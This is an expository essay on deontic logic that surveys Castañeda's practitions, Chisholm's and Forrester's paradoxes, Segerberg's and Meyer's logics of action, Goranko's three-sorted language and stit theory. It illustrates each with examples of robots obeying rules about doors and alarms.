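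Castañeda's example is a professor who ought to attend a graduation ceremony and to wear academic dress if he attends. Applying the method to Jones gives a consistent set. The condition in sentence 2 is the proposition g, not the practition G, so Jones has a duty to tell only if he actually goes; a duty to go is not enough. Jones stays at home, so his only duty about telling is O¬T.

This removes the contradiction but not the redundancy. By Castañeda's second law, O(g → T) is equivalent to g → OT, which follows from ¬g alone. So if Jones stays at home, it is also true that if he goes, he ought to burn down their barn. Castañeda accepts ordinary "if … then" here because he regards rules as largely arbitrary stipulations that need no deeper link between condition and duty. That may be a fair account of how people make rules, but it is less satisfactory for identifying which rules they have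 made. A program that used these formulas would have to store the adopted rules separately from their consequences.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a second difficulty to Castañeda's solution, known as the pragmatic oddity. OG and O¬T are both true, so by the third law O(G & ¬T) is true. This means that Jones ought to go and not tell anyone he is coming, a conclusion no one would draw from the four sentences.

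This matters more for a machine than for Jones. Suppose a robot predicts that it will not go, derives both the duty to go and the duty not to tell, and then looks for a plan that satisfies them. The only such plan is to go unannounced. But going makes g true, so the ban on telling no longer applies and the robot has broken the duty to tell. The derived duty not to tell is correct if the robot stays put, but is no use to it while it is still deciding whether to go.

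### Gentle murder

The philosopher James Forrester published the next puzzle in 1984, three years after Castañeda announced a solution to all the paradoxes of deontic logic. In a 1985 talk, Castañeda called Forrester's puzzle the deepest of them. It has three premises: Smith ought not to murder Jones; if Smith does murder Jones, he ought to do it gently; and Smith does murder Jones.

Let m be "Smith murders Jones" and k "Smith murders Jones gently".

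1. O¬m
2. m → Ok
3. m
4. Ok, from 2 and 3
5. k → m, since a gentle murder is a murder
6. Om, from 4 and 5 by inheritance

Lines 1 and 6 contradict each other by axiom D. (Forrester started from O(m → k) and used an extra principle, which is not part of SDL, to reach line 2.)

Castañeda's distinction deals with line 2, where the murder is a circumstance and the gentle murder is what the rule prescribes, formalized as m → OK. With m, this gives OK, "Smith ought to murder Jones gently". But if "to murder gently" implies "to murder", the restricted inheritance rule yields OM, which contradicts O¬M. The step from OK to OM involves only practitions, since murdering and murdering gently are both things for Smith to do, and they happen at the same time.

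Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, nevertheless defends a solution similar to Castañeda's. He argues that O should apply to imperatives, and that "if Smith murders Jones gently, then Smith murders Jones" is a conditional about facts, so nothing about what Smith ought to do follows from it. This is correct, but Joaquin also accepts that "go and clean your room" implies "clean your room". By the same standard, "murder Jones gently" seems to imply "murder Jones", since anyone who carries out the first instruction also carries out the second.

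A ban on murder covers gentle murder only because murdering gently is a way of murdering. If we denied that K implies M, we could no longer derive O¬K from O¬M, and Smith could murder Jones gently without breaking the ban.

A better repair changes what the second rule prescribes. One option is to keep the murder entirely in the condition and prescribe only the gentleness, as in m → O(Smith to give Jones a sedative). This works if the gentleness is a separate action. It works less well if the gentleness is only the manner of the action, as with a robot that must not hit people but, if it does hit someone, must hit them slowly.

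The other option is to state the rule as a prohibition. With V for "Smith to murder Jones violently", it becomes m → O¬V. Together with m this gives O¬V, which is compatible with O¬M and does not require Smith to murder anyone. But O¬V already followed from O¬M, so the second rule adds nothing in this logic. A monitor that counts violations of the adopted rules would still record one for a gentle murder and two for a violent one.

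Forrester himself suspected the inheritance rule. Unlike the Samaritan, this puzzle gives a defender of practitions no obvious reason to keep it.

### Alchourrón's objection

Castañeda's solutions depend on which formulas imply which others. The Argentine logician Carlos Alchourrón argued that Castañeda's account of when an obligation is true supports different implications. His reconstruction of the account in *Prescripciones y normas* (1981) starts with a set of facts and the practitions that a group of agents has adopted. It then adds to the facts a statement that the agents carry out all of those practitions. OA is true if this enlarged set implies that someone carries out A.

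Suppose the warehouse staff have adopted "the robot to close the door". The enlarged set then contains "the robot closes the door", even on a night when the robot does nothing. This is reasonable because obligations describe what would happen if everyone complied.

But the first law fails. The enlarged set may imply p even when p is false, which can make O(p & A) true. In the other direction, p and OA guarantee O(p & A) only if the enlarged set implies every true proposition. In that case, what is obligatory is exactly what happens. The second law, on conditionals, fails for similar reasons.

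Alchourrón's other result brings back the paradoxes. Arthur ought to bandage the man he will murder. If this is true in the form O(B & m), the enlarged set implies that Arthur bandages the man and that Arthur murders him. "Arthur murders him" is the statement that Arthur carries out the practition "Arthur to murder him", so it follows that Arthur ought to murder him. By the same reasoning, OG and O(g → T) yield OT, and Chisholm's contradiction returns.

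In *Implicación y verdad deónticas*, Castañeda replied that Alchourrón had attacked an unpublished draft, not the theory in Castañeda's 1975 book *Thinking and Doing*. He admitted, however, that the book had a serious omission. Its account of truth covered only prime practitions, those with no propositions among their parts, and he agreed that the account was not equivalent to the book's logic. He denied that this made the logic wrong, since he thought only a comparison with people's actual reasoning could show that. He added that his answer to the Good Samaritan paradox doesn't use the law for moving circumstances out of O. It requires only that B & m does not imply the practition M.

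That last point does not help with the second result, in which O(B & m) implies OM whether or not B & m implies M. The limit to prime practitions is more promising. If the account of truth does not cover B & m, one can let the laws determine that O(B & m) means only m & OB. Arthur then has no duty to murder. But the laws then become part of the definition of O, so one can no longer appeal to the account of truth to justify them.

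Alchourrón proposed a different repair, which leaves the adopted practitions as they are instead of replacing them with statements that agents carry them out. Obligations then follow from the practitions together with all the facts. This validates Castañeda's laws, but it presupposes a logic of practitions, which the account was supposed to explain. According to Kapitan, Castañeda's 1983 revision of his definition also combines adopted practitions with true propositions. The same worry about circularity seems to apply.

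The formal models in the 1981 chapter avoid the clash in another way. Propositions have the same value in every world of a model, while practitions can vary between worlds. A circumstance can therefore be moved into or out of the scope of O without changing the formula's truth value. The models contain no rule linking m to M, so they do not support inferring OM from O(B & m). Someone building a compliance checker would have to add that link so that the program could identify m as the proposition that M has been fulfilled.

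### Conditional operators and time

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Castañeda's proposal with other "action or agent" solutions, which separate obligatory actions from the circumstances of obligation. The main alternatives to his proposal change the conditional or add time to the logic.

The usual way to change the conditional is to adopt a dyadic operator like von Wright's O(B/A). Chisholm's second and third sentences become O(t/g) and O(¬t/¬g). On a common reading, O(t/g) is true if Jones tells in the best of the worlds where he goes, and O(¬t/¬g) is true if he does not tell in the best of the worlds where he does not go, so the two are compatible. This reading handles gentle murder just as easily, because the best worlds overall contain no murder, and the best of the worlds with a murder contain a gentle one.

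It is hard to get from such a rule to an instruction. O(¬t/¬g) and the fact that Jones stays at home do not yield O¬t, because that step would restore the contradiction. But a conditional duty that never becomes an actual duty is of little use to Jones. Castañeda objects instead that dyadic logics let an extra fact cancel a duty, which he thinks gives up too much for a few exceptional cases. If a man kills the woman he ought to marry, the duty lapses, but most facts make no difference to it. Castañeda prefers to list the conditions that cancel a duty in each system of rules.

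One way to derive instructions from conditionals is to track when each obligation holds. In the encyclopedia's example, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you will see the friend on Saturday. On Monday you ought to keep the promise, so you ought not to apologize on Saturday. By Friday it is too late to keep the promise, and from then on you ought to apologize. The two duties don't conflict because they hold at different times.

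Chisholm's story fits this treatment less well, because Jones would normally tell his neighbors that he is coming before he sets out. Under the temporal account, he ought to tell them while he can still go, even if he is certain to stay at home. Under Castañeda's account, he ought not to tell them in that case. Neither answer is obviously right for a robot that expects to fail. If it announces its arrival, people may wait for help that never comes, but if it acts on its forecast, it adapts its duties to a failure it could still prevent.

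Castañeda thought there was no need to attach times to obligations. In "Pat ought to mail an apology at 3 p.m.", the time modifies the mailing rather than the obligation. He treated fallback plans the same way: do A1 at the first step, then at the second do A2 if you have done A1 and B2 if you have not. The steps already completed or missed are circumstances, and the remaining ones are practitions.

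Some conflicts between obligations can't be resolved by assigning the obligations different times. The logicians Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot imagined cottage rules under which there must be no dog. If there is no dog, there must be no warning sign, but if there is a dog, there must be a sign. When there is a dog, all the rules apply at once, and the temporal logic the encyclopedia examines becomes inconsistent. Gentle murder is similar, because the murder and its gentleness take place together. Castañeda's method gives a consistent answer about the dog if someone is responsible for the cottage, although it also implies that this person ought to have a warning sign and no dog.

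| Approach | Jones, who will not go | Gentle murder | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitions | Ought to go, and ought not to tell | Contradiction returns | Combines the two duties |
| Dyadic operator | Ought to tell given that he goes, and not to tell given that he does not | Consistent | Deriving an actual duty |
| Dated obligations | Ought to tell until it is too late to go | No help if both happen at once | Rules that apply simultaneously |

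Saint-Croix and Thomason, in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, argue that Chisholm's paradox has no single solution because it combines several problems, including how unconditional "oughts" depend on context and how to formalize conditional ones. The table is consistent with this view. Practitions identify what a rule prescribes, but they do not rank the ways of breaking it, and solving the gentle murder paradox requires such a ranking.

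Practitions also require an agent to do what is prescribed. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a car's doors ought to be closed, and if they are open, a warning light ought to come on. The dyadic and temporal logics can state this directly, but Castañeda's logic needs an agent for the light. If the rule names the warning system, a dead bulb puts the system in breach, but if it names the manufacturer, the breach may date from the day the car was built.

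## Action terms in the logics of Segerberg and Meyer

Castañeda's logic requires an agent for every prescribed action. The Swedish logician Krister Segerberg returned to von Wright's simpler arrangement, in which deontic operators apply to names of actions and no agent appears. *A deontic logic of action* (Segerberg, 1982) also gives a mathematical account of what these names stand for, which von Wright's 1951 system lacked.

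Earlier logicians had tried to compute the status of a compound action from the status of its parts. Kulicki and Trypuz's *How to build a deontic action logic* describes one such system, which Kalinowski began in 1953 and Fisher extended in 1961. It classes actions as good, neutral or bad. Good actions are obligatory, bad ones are forbidden, and two neutral actions done together are neutral. So if driving and drinking are each neutral, drinking while driving is also neutral, and therefore permitted. Segerberg avoided this by making an action's status depend on the particular ways of carrying it out.

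### Two grammars and a set of outcomes

Areces and colleagues restate Segerberg's language with two separate grammars. The first builds action terms from basic names such as *driving*:

- α ⊔ β is a free choice between α and β.
- α ⊓ β is doing α and β at the same time.
- −α is the complement of α, which covers everything other than α.
- 0 is the impossible action, and 1 is the universal action, which covers anything at all.

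The second grammar builds formulas. The simplest are Pα, Fα and α = β, which means that α and β are the same action. The usual connectives join these into longer formulas. Since no formula is an action term, PPα and α → Fα are ungrammatical, as they were in von Wright's 1951 system. Unlike in his system, each grammar has its own signs for joining expressions.

A model contains a set of outcomes, the ways an action might turn out, and each action term stands for a set of these outcomes. A choice between two actions stands for the outcomes of either, their simultaneous performance stands for the outcomes they share, and the complement of an action stands for all the other outcomes in the model. An outcome may be permitted, forbidden or neither, but not both. Pα is true if all of α's outcomes are permitted, and Fα is true if all of them are forbidden.

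Three axioms govern the operators:

- P(α ⊔ β) ↔ (Pα & Pβ)
- F(α ⊔ β) ↔ (Fα & Fβ)
- (Pα & Fα) ↔ α = 0

The third axiom may look odd, but it holds because an action with no outcomes has none that aren't permitted and none that aren't forbidden, so it counts as both permitted and forbidden. Together with the laws for combining sets and the laws of propositional logic, these axioms yield exactly the formulas that are true in every model.

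### Drinking, driving and parking

Areces and colleagues illustrate the logic with the actions of drinking, driving and parking, where parking is the complement of driving. Here is a version with four outcomes.

| Outcome | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Driving sober | Permitted |
| 2. Driving while drinking | Forbidden |
| 3. Parking while drinking | Neither |
| 4. Parking sober | Permitted |

Driving stands for outcomes 1 and 2, parking for 3 and 4, and drinking for 2 and 3. F(drinking ⊓ driving) is true because the only outcome in which someone does both is outcome 2, which is forbidden. P(drinking ⊓ parking) and F(drinking ⊓ parking) are both false because outcome 3 is neither permitted nor forbidden. "Not permitted" is therefore weaker than "forbidden", whereas von Wright treated them as equivalent in 1951.

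Driving as such is also neither permitted nor forbidden, but in this case because it has one permitted outcome and one forbidden outcome. Giving outcome 3 a status would not change this. In Segerberg's terms, the principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted can hold for outcomes without holding for actions.

One could add the principle as an axiom for basic actions, but Castro and Kulicki describe an unwelcome result in *Deontic Logics based on Boolean Algebra*. Suppose driving is permitted and it is possible to smoke while driving. Then smoking while driving is permitted, so smoking has at least one permitted outcome and cannot be forbidden. The new axiom then implies that every way of smoking is permitted, including smoking when not driving.

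Later logicians preferred to start from a finite list of basic actions and apply the principle only to the most specific combinations. If the basic actions are closing the door and switching on the alarm, these combinations are the four that von Wright used in his truth-tables. No two of them overlap, so permitting one does not imply that another is permitted.

### Strong and weak permission

The first axiom reverses von Wright's principle of distribution. Von Wright required only one of the options to be permitted, but Segerberg requires both, which matches the ordinary use of "or" in permissions.

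The older notion of permission can still be expressed as ¬Fα, which means that at least one way of doing α is not forbidden. By the second axiom, ¬F(α ⊔ β) is equivalent to ¬Fα ∨ ¬Fβ, which is von Wright's principle. Areces and colleagues call Pα strong permission and ¬Fα weak permission. In the example, driving is only weakly permitted.

Adding free choice to the 1951 system would have made every act permitted if even one act was obligatory. Segerberg's logic avoids this problem because, on the definition of obligation closest to von Wright's, obligation does not imply strong permission.

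Strong permission has its own drawback, which is that Pα implies P(α ⊓ β) for any action β. This follows from the first axiom, because doing α together with β is one way of doing α, so α is the same as α ⊔ (α ⊓ β). For example, permission to drive implies permission to drive while drinking, and Areces and colleagues warn that permission to smoke implies permission to smoke and kill.

This is correct if permission means permission in all circumstances, but few authorities issue permissions of that kind. Someone who wants to permit ordinary driving could write P(driving ⊓ −drinking), but this still permits driving sober through a red light. The formula would have to include every further exception. For most purposes it would be safer to list what is forbidden and rely on weak permission for the rest. Weak permission provides very little information, though, because a robot that knows only ¬F(driving)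 knows that some way of driving is not forbidden, but not which one.

### Four ways to define obligation

Segerberg's logic has no basic symbol for obligation. The obvious way to define one is to call α obligatory if its complement is forbidden, so Oα means F(−α). Ross's inference is then valid, as it was in von Wright's 1951 system, because a ban on not posting the letter includes a ban on neither posting nor burning it.

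The definition also makes the universal action obligatory in every model, because its complement, 0, is always forbidden. So the empty duty that von Wright called nonsense is a theorem. His Principle of Permission no longer holds, because some models forbid every outcome, which Areces and colleagues call deontic hell.

Castro and Kulicki compare this definition with three alternatives. One defines Oα as ¬P(−α), meaning that some way of not doing α isn't permitted. Suppose killing is forbidden. Killing violently is one way of not killing gently, and it isn't permitted, so the definition makes killing gently obligatory, whether or not anyone kills.

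A third definition makes α obligatory when α is strongly permitted and −α is forbidden. This blocks Ross's inference, since an obligation to post or burn the letter would require permission to burn it. But it allows only one obligatory action at a time. If α and β were both obligatory, any outcome of α that was not an outcome of β would be permitted because α is permitted, and forbidden because −β is forbidden. No such outcome can exist, and the same holds with α and β swapped, so they must be the same action. A robot could have one duty to close the door and switch on the alarm, but not a separate duty to do each.

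The last option, from Trypuz and Kulicki, is to make O a basic operator with its own axioms. Under these axioms, every obligatory action is permitted, the impossible action is never obligatory, and if two actions are each obligatory, doing them together is also obligatory. The obligation to do α then no longer implies that failing to do α is forbidden.

| Meaning of Oα | Does Ross's inference hold? | Main difficulty |
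|---|---|---|
| F(−α) | Yes | Derived duties offer forbidden alternatives |
| ¬P(−α) | No | Gentle killing becomes obligatory |
| Pα & F(−α) | No | Only one obligatory action at a time |
| Basic operator with its own axioms | No | Failing to act need not be forbidden |

The first of these seems best for checking whether a robot has complied, provided nobody uses the derived formulas as instructions. An action that is obligatory in this sense may have forbidden outcomes, which Castro and Kulicki consider a drawback. For a robot this is often an advantage, because a duty to close the door should not imply that closing it on someone's hand is permitted.

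### Adding facts

Like von Wright's original system, Segerberg's has no letters for factual sentences. Areces and colleagues add them, so "You are not permitted to drive without a license" can be written as ¬(¬l & P(driving)), where l is the sentence "you have a license". The operators still apply only to action terms.

The addition is easy because Areces and colleagues have rebuilt the logic to interpret actions in one algebra and formulas in another. They treat P and F as functions from the first to the second, so either algebra can be changed without changing the other. For example, suppose that John is forbidden to drive if he has no license, and that he is not forbidden to drive. Classical logic implies that he has a license, although he might be driving in an emergency. Areces and colleagues block this inference by interpreting formulas in a Heyting algebra, where ruling out "John has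 no license" does not establish that he has one.

Areces and colleagues also consider a looser reading of the action terms, as anything that norms can regulate, so "the fence is white" can be a term but "it is raining" cannot. They apply this reading to an example from the literature on broken obligations: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and there is a fence. These sentences are inconsistent in SDL once we add that a white fence is a fence. Areces and colleagues write the third sentence as *fenced* = 1, so that every outcome includes the fence, and their version is consistent.

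The consistency has a serious drawback, however. The first rule forbids *fenced*, which is now the universal action, so every outcome is forbidden. F(−α) is then true for every α, so everything is obligatory, including both that the fence be white and that it not be white.

### Whose action?

Segerberg's terms name actions but not agents. If a passenger drinks while a friend drives, the outcome belongs to both drinking and driving, so F(drinking ⊓ driving) forbids it. One can introduce basic names such as *driver drinks* and *passenger drinks*, but they are unrelated in the logic.

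Some rules don't need to specify an agent. In work on faulty software that Areces and colleagues mention, the formula F(read ⊓ write) forbids reading from a memory location while writing to it. Doing both at once may make the data inconsistent, no matter which program reads and which writes.

When the list of basic actions is finite, the outcome in which nobody performs any listed action needs special attention. Castro and Kulicki note that it could represent an outside agent's behavior or doing nothing. A gust that shuts the door while the robot stands idle would be an example. Some versions of the logic exclude this outcome with an axiom that at least one listed action always occurs. Those versions need a named action for idleness, such as *skip*.

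More recent logics attach the agent to the action. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, writes O_i(α_i | φ) for "agent i ought to perform α_i under condition φ". The index on the operator always matches the index on the action, so the notation cannot express an obligation on the guard that the robot close the door. In this logic, an agent ought to choose the available action with the best expected result. In a standard puzzle, rising water threatens ten miners in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

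### Meyer's reduction to violations

Segerberg's terms also cannot express order in time. If a robot closes the door and switches on the alarm a minute later, α ⊓ β does not describe what it did, because the two actions did not happen together. The computer scientist John-Jules Meyer added sequences in 1988 by building deontic logic on dynamic logic, a formalism for reasoning about what computer programs do.

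In dynamic logic, [α]φ means that φ is true after every execution of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one. The term α;β stands for α followed by β. Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, a retrospective from 2019, traces his approach to Alan Ross Anderson, who had introduced a sentence V meaning that a violation has occurred. For Anderson, p is obligatory if the falsity of p necessarily leads to V. Meyer applied the idea to actions:

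- Fα means [α]V.
- Pα means ¬Fα, or equivalently ⟨α⟩¬V.
- Oα means F(−α).

Permission here is weak permission. Driving is permitted if some way of driving avoids a violation, even if driving while drinking does not.

The language can now describe the effects of actions. [close]c means that the door is closed whenever the robot has run its *close* routine, and ⟨close⟩¬c means that the routine can run and leave the door open. "If the door is open, close it" is written ¬c → O(close), which combines a factual sentence with an obligation on an action.

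### Which paradoxes disappear

Separating actions from assertions makes some troublesome formulas ungrammatical. In SDL, the Good Samaritan paradox begins with O(h & r), where h describes the help and r the robbery. In Meyer's language r is a sentence, so neither O(h & r) nor the conclusion Or is a formula. The natural translation is r → O(help), which does not imply a duty to rob. Nested obligations are also ungrammatical.

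This depends on translating the robbery as a fact. The grammar also allows O(rob; help), and since O(α;β) implies Oα, that translation would make the robbery obligatory again. Castañeda's round and square brackets required the same care in translation.

Ross's paradox remains, because posting and burning are both actions. Meyer's logic also has the corresponding principle for permission: if posting the letter is permitted, then posting or burning it is permitted. Meyer explains this by reading the choice as one that somebody else may make for the agent. He can also define strong permission, as [α]¬V, but then the drink-driving problem returns. In his example, permission to fire a gun implies permission to fire it while aiming at the president. Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa proposed attaching a context to each permission, which is a list of the other actions that matter to it. Somebody has to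 write this list, and if it leaves out aiming at the president, the permission does not extend to firing the gun while aiming at him.

Sequences help with Chisholm's puzzle. Meyer distinguishes three versions, depending on whether the second action comes after the first, at the same time, or before it. The first version is easy to write as Oα, [α]Oβ and [−α]O(−β). The last two duties cannot conflict, because one holds after α and the other after its omission. Gentle murder is an example of the simultaneous version. Meyer reports that the logic can represent all three versions if it has a separate violation sentence for each norm. None of the three versions includes Chisholm's last premise, that Jones does not go. Dynamic logic can express what would be true after an action, but not that anyone performs it.

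### Violations in the final state

Under Meyer's definition, whether an action is permitted depends only on how things stand when it is over. Ron van der Meyden objected in 1996 that ⟨α⟩Pβ then implies P(α;β). For example, if opening the door is permitted after killing the president, then it is permitted to kill the president and then open the door. He proposed marking individual steps as permitted and counting a sequence as permitted only if every step is marked.

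A related difficulty arises when an agent has already done something wrong. If a robot has damaged a shelf and V remains true until somebody repairs the shelf, every action that leaves it damaged is forbidden, including recharging the battery. Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa therefore compared the situation before and after each action.

| Before | After | Status of the action |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | Violation | Makes things worse |
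| No violation | No violation | Neutral |
| Violation | Violation | Neutral |
| Violation | No violation | Makes things better |

Recharging the battery is now neutral, and repairing the shelf is an improvement. With a separate violation sentence for each norm, the robot can also tell an old offense from a new one, which it could not do from a log that recorded only "violation" at every step.

### What it is not to do something

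Both logics usually define obligation through the complement of an action, so they need an account of what an agent does when it does not do α. Segerberg's account is simple because all his actions take a single step. The complement of closing the door is every outcome that is not a closing.

Complements also explain why these logics, like von Wright's, deal with kinds of action. Kulicki and Trypuz point out that a particular closing of the door has no particular action as its negation, since countless different actions would be ways of not performing it.

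Not doing an action is harder to define when the action is a sequence. Suppose a robot has to close the door and then switch on the alarm. Kulicki and Trypuz list four accounts of what would count as not doing this.

| Account | Not doing "close, then alarm" |
|---|---|
| Full complement | Any change from one state of the world to another that the sequence does not produce |
| Broersen | The same, but only changes to states the robot can reach |
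| Wansing | Not closing, then not switching on |
| Meyer | Either not closing, or closing and then not switching on |

The full complement includes changes that no robot could make, and no algorithm can decide every formula of the resulting logic. Broersen's version removes the impossible changes. Wansing's version is technically convenient because it pushes every negation down to the basic actions, but it leaves out the case where the robot closes the door and doesn't switch on the alarm. Under Meyer's definition of obligation, O(close; alarm) would then mean that not closing the door and then not switching on the alarm leads to a violation, so a robot that closed the door could leave the alarm off without violating the obligation.

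Meyer's account fits the ordinary understanding of such a duty. O(α;β) means that the complement of α;β is forbidden, and that complement is a choice between −α and α;−β. A choice is forbidden when both options are, so −α is forbidden, and −β is forbidden after α. O(α;β) is therefore equivalent to Oα & [α]Oβ. The robot has to close the door, and once it has done so, it has to switch on the alarm.

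Meyer defined the complement by the names of actions, so two actions with the same effect can count as different. A robot that kicks away the doorstop and lets the door swing shut has not performed *close*, even if the final state is the same. Meyer admits that this may be controversial, and it is hard to combine with a violation sentence that depends only on the final state. If *close* is obligatory, kicking away the doorstop must end in a violation, but running the *close* routine ends in the same state, so it also ends in a violation. To require a particular method, a designer would have to record in the state which method the robot used, or mark the step itself as van der Meyden does.

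Another complication is where an action ends. In Meyer's semantics, *close* covers every endless course of action that begins with closing, including those that continue with switching on the alarm, so it covers the same courses as *close* ⊔ (*close*; *alarm*). If we could swap these terms freely, a ban on closing the door would imply a ban on closing it and then doing anything else, even if the next action repaired the violation. After one forbidden action, everything would be forbidden, and so everything would be obligatory, including impossible actions. Albert Anglberger published paradoxes of this kind in 2008.

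Meyer replies that his logic does not allow the swap, because it evaluates violations at the point where the term stops specifying what to do. But under this rule, something can be true after each of two actions and yet not be true after the choice between them. Suppose every action takes a minute. Then a minute has passed after closing the door, and also after not closing it. But "closing or not closing" specifies nothing, so the logic evaluates the result before any time has passed. Much of the later work avoids these problems by allowing only basic actions to have complements.

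Areces and colleagues suggest another meaning for −α. If an action term stands for the plans that would carry out the action, −α can mean that no plan for α is possible. A robot may then have neither a plan for crossing a room nor a proof that crossing is impossible, so α ⊔ −α no longer covers every case. This is a sensible description of a robot with poor sensors. But −α no longer means doing something other than α, so one could no longer define the duty to do α as F(−α).

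### Goranko's three sorts

None of these logics can express that a particular agent has broken a rule. Segerberg's has no agents, and Meyer's cannot express that anyone acts. Goranko proposes a language that includes agents and can express that they act, with separate grammars for actions, norms and propositions. He holds that norms apply primarily to agents and their actions, and concludes that "von Wright's original idea was the right one."

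A norm in this language can apply to one agent, to everyone, or to everyone who meets a condition. It is neither true nor false, but three kinds of proposition relate it to the facts: that the norm is in force, that an agent complies with it, and that an agent performs an action.

One of Goranko's examples concerns a man smoking in a building where smoking is forbidden. With some steps filled in, it runs as follows.

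1. Anyone in the building is forbidden to smoke. (Norm)
2. Norris is in the building. (Fact)
3. So Norris is forbidden to smoke. (Norm for one agent)
4. Norris smokes. (Proposition that he performs an action)
5. So Norris violates the norm in line 3. (Proposition about compliance)

Each line belongs to a definite category, and the rules of inference specify which categories they connect. The language can also express a safety officer's duty to impose a duty on a robot, without nesting one obligation directly inside another. "The robot is obliged to close the door" is a proposition, making it true is an action, and the officer can be obliged to perform that action.

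Goranko acknowledges that the framework is incomplete. Its models specify which basic actions are obligatory, permitted and forbidden for each agent in each state, and obligatory actions must be permitted. They do not yet determine the status of choices, sequences or complements, so Ross's inference is neither valid nor invalid. Goranko expects the separate categories to block Prior's paradox of commitment, but von Wright's version of that paradox involves only actions. Conditional norms are a more promising way to express commitment, although by Goranko's definition such a norm is in force whenever nobody meets its condition. For example, on a night when no robot has damaged a fence, the definition puts in force the norm that any robot that has damaged one ought to conceal the damage.

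Goranko keeps ought-to-be by defining it through ought-to-do. For any proposition φ, the language has an action of seeing to it that φ, and "it ought to be that φ" means one ought to perform this action. "The door ought to be closed" becomes a norm that everyone see to it that the door is closed. An agent performs the action if φ is true whatever the other agents do. In the published definition, however, the truth of a simple fact depends only on the current state, so everyone beside a closed door counts as seeing to it that the door is closed. It would make more sense to evaluate φ in the next state.

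With that correction, if the guard closes the door one night but could have left it open, the robot has violated a norm that applies to everyone, because it has not seen to it that the door is closed. The door is still closed, as it ought to be. The original sentence did not imply that the robot had violated anything. Meyer reports that he, d'Altan and Wieringa argued in 1996 that ought-to-be does not reduce to ought-to-do. They kept a violation-based logic of actions and added Anderson's operator on propositions, so that a closed door could satisfy one norm whether or not the robot had satisfied the other.

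## Obligations on sentences about agency

Goranko's language can turn any proposition into the action of seeing to it that the proposition is true, but it also has names for actions such as smoking. In 1988 the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed a grammar that needs no action names. O is still an operator on sentences, as in SDL, but it is restricted to sentences stating that an agent sees to something.

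*Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap 1991) argues against treating an action as an event that happens to have an agent. People often put an action sentence inside a longer one, as in "Jones refrained from buttering the toast" or "Mary demanded that Jones butter the toast". Theories of events explain the action sentence on its own but not the longer sentences, partly because sentences have negations and events do not. "Sees to it that" (stit) takes any sentence and yields a sentence, so the result can go inside negations, demands and obligations. Castañeda's practitions are less flexible because nothing in his system turns an arbitrary sentence into a practition.

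### A tree of choices

Belnap and Perloff define seeing to something by what an agent's choice guarantees. Their models are trees in which each moment has one past and may have many futures. A history is one complete path through the tree. An agent's choice narrows the histories to a group, and chance and other agents determine which of them occurs. An example is the robot beside an open door on a windy night.

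```
                      ┌── no gust ──  h1: door closed
         ┌── pushes ──┤
         │            └── gust ─────  h2: door closed
   now ──┤
         │            ┌── gust ─────  h3: door closed
         └── waits ───┤
                      └── no gust ──  h4: door open
```

Let [robot: p] stand for "the robot sees to it that p". On the simplest definition, named after Brian Chellas, [robot: p] is true on a history if p is true on every history in the same choice. The door ends up closed on h1, h2 and h3, but the robot sees to it only on h1 and h2, because on h3 it waited, and waiting could also have left the door open.

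This definition counts agents as seeing to things they cannot affect. Two and two make four on every history, so the robot sees to that whatever it does. Chellas (1992), in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, admits that his own theory from the 1960s had this result and says he no longer believes it. The "deliberative" version of stit adds a second condition, that p is false on at least one history through the present moment. The closed door meets this condition because the door is not closed on h4. Belnap and Perloff's original version, "achievement" stit, has the same two parts but concerns an earlier choice. It requires that this choice guaranteed that the door would be closed now, and that without the guarantee the door might have been open now.

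Von Wright also held that nobody can close a door that is about to close of itself, but his test and deliberative stit give different results on h2. For von Wright, the robot merely lets the door close, because the gust would have shut it anyway. Under deliberative stit, the robot sees to it that the door closes, because the gust was still uncertain when the robot pushed.

In another way, stit is very strict. If the latch fails once in a thousand pushes, pushing does not guarantee a closed door, so the robot does not see to it that the door is closed, even on the 999 occasions when the latch holds.

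### The strict and the libertarian thesis

Belnap's Restricted Complement Thesis is that imperatives, obligations, permissions, prohibitions, promises, plans and statements of ability must all take complements about agency. He also holds that a sentence is about an agent's doing something exactly when a stit sentence can paraphrase it. He concludes that a theory covering every obligation to see to something covers every obligation.

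The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Complements* contrasts the libertarian thesis, which allows a deontic operator before any sentence, with the strict thesis, which requires an operator ascribing agency immediately after the deontic operator. Both allow "It is obligatory that the robot sees to it that the door is closed." The strict thesis excludes omissions such as "the robot does not see to it that the door is closed", because they begin with a negation, unless an extra "sees to it that" (stit) operator is placed in front.

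| Status of closing the door | Libertarian | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | O¬[robot: closed] | O[robot: ¬[robot: closed]] |
| Permitted | ¬O¬[robot: closed] | ¬O[robot: ¬[robot: closed]] |
| Not obligatory | ¬O[robot: closed] | ¬O[robot: closed] |
| Optional | ¬O[robot: closed] & ¬O¬[robot: closed] | ¬O[robot: closed] & ¬O[robot: ¬[robot: closed]] |

The strict prohibition reads "the robot ought to see to it that it does not see to it that the door is closed". In the tree, the robot obeys this prohibition by waiting, even on h3, where the gust shuts the door. The robot could not fulfill O[robot: ¬closed] here, because neither choice guarantees an open door.

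The extra stit changes nothing under Chellas's definition. If waiting does not guarantee a closed door, this holds on every history in which the robot waits, so by waiting the robot guarantees that it does not see to the door's being closed. The extra stit does matter under deliberative stit, which also requires that the robot could have seen to the door's being closed. Belnap's example is the sickle moon that hung in the sky last night. You did not see to it that the moon hung there, but you did not see to your not doing so either.

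This affects standing bans. Suppose a robot must never open the fire doors, and tonight the doors are locked. Under deliberative stit, the robot cannot open them, so it cannot refrain from opening them either. If agents have only duties they can fulfill, the strict version of the ban lapses until someone unlocks the doors. The libertarian version stays in force and the robot complies without trying, which is probably what whoever wrote the rule intended.

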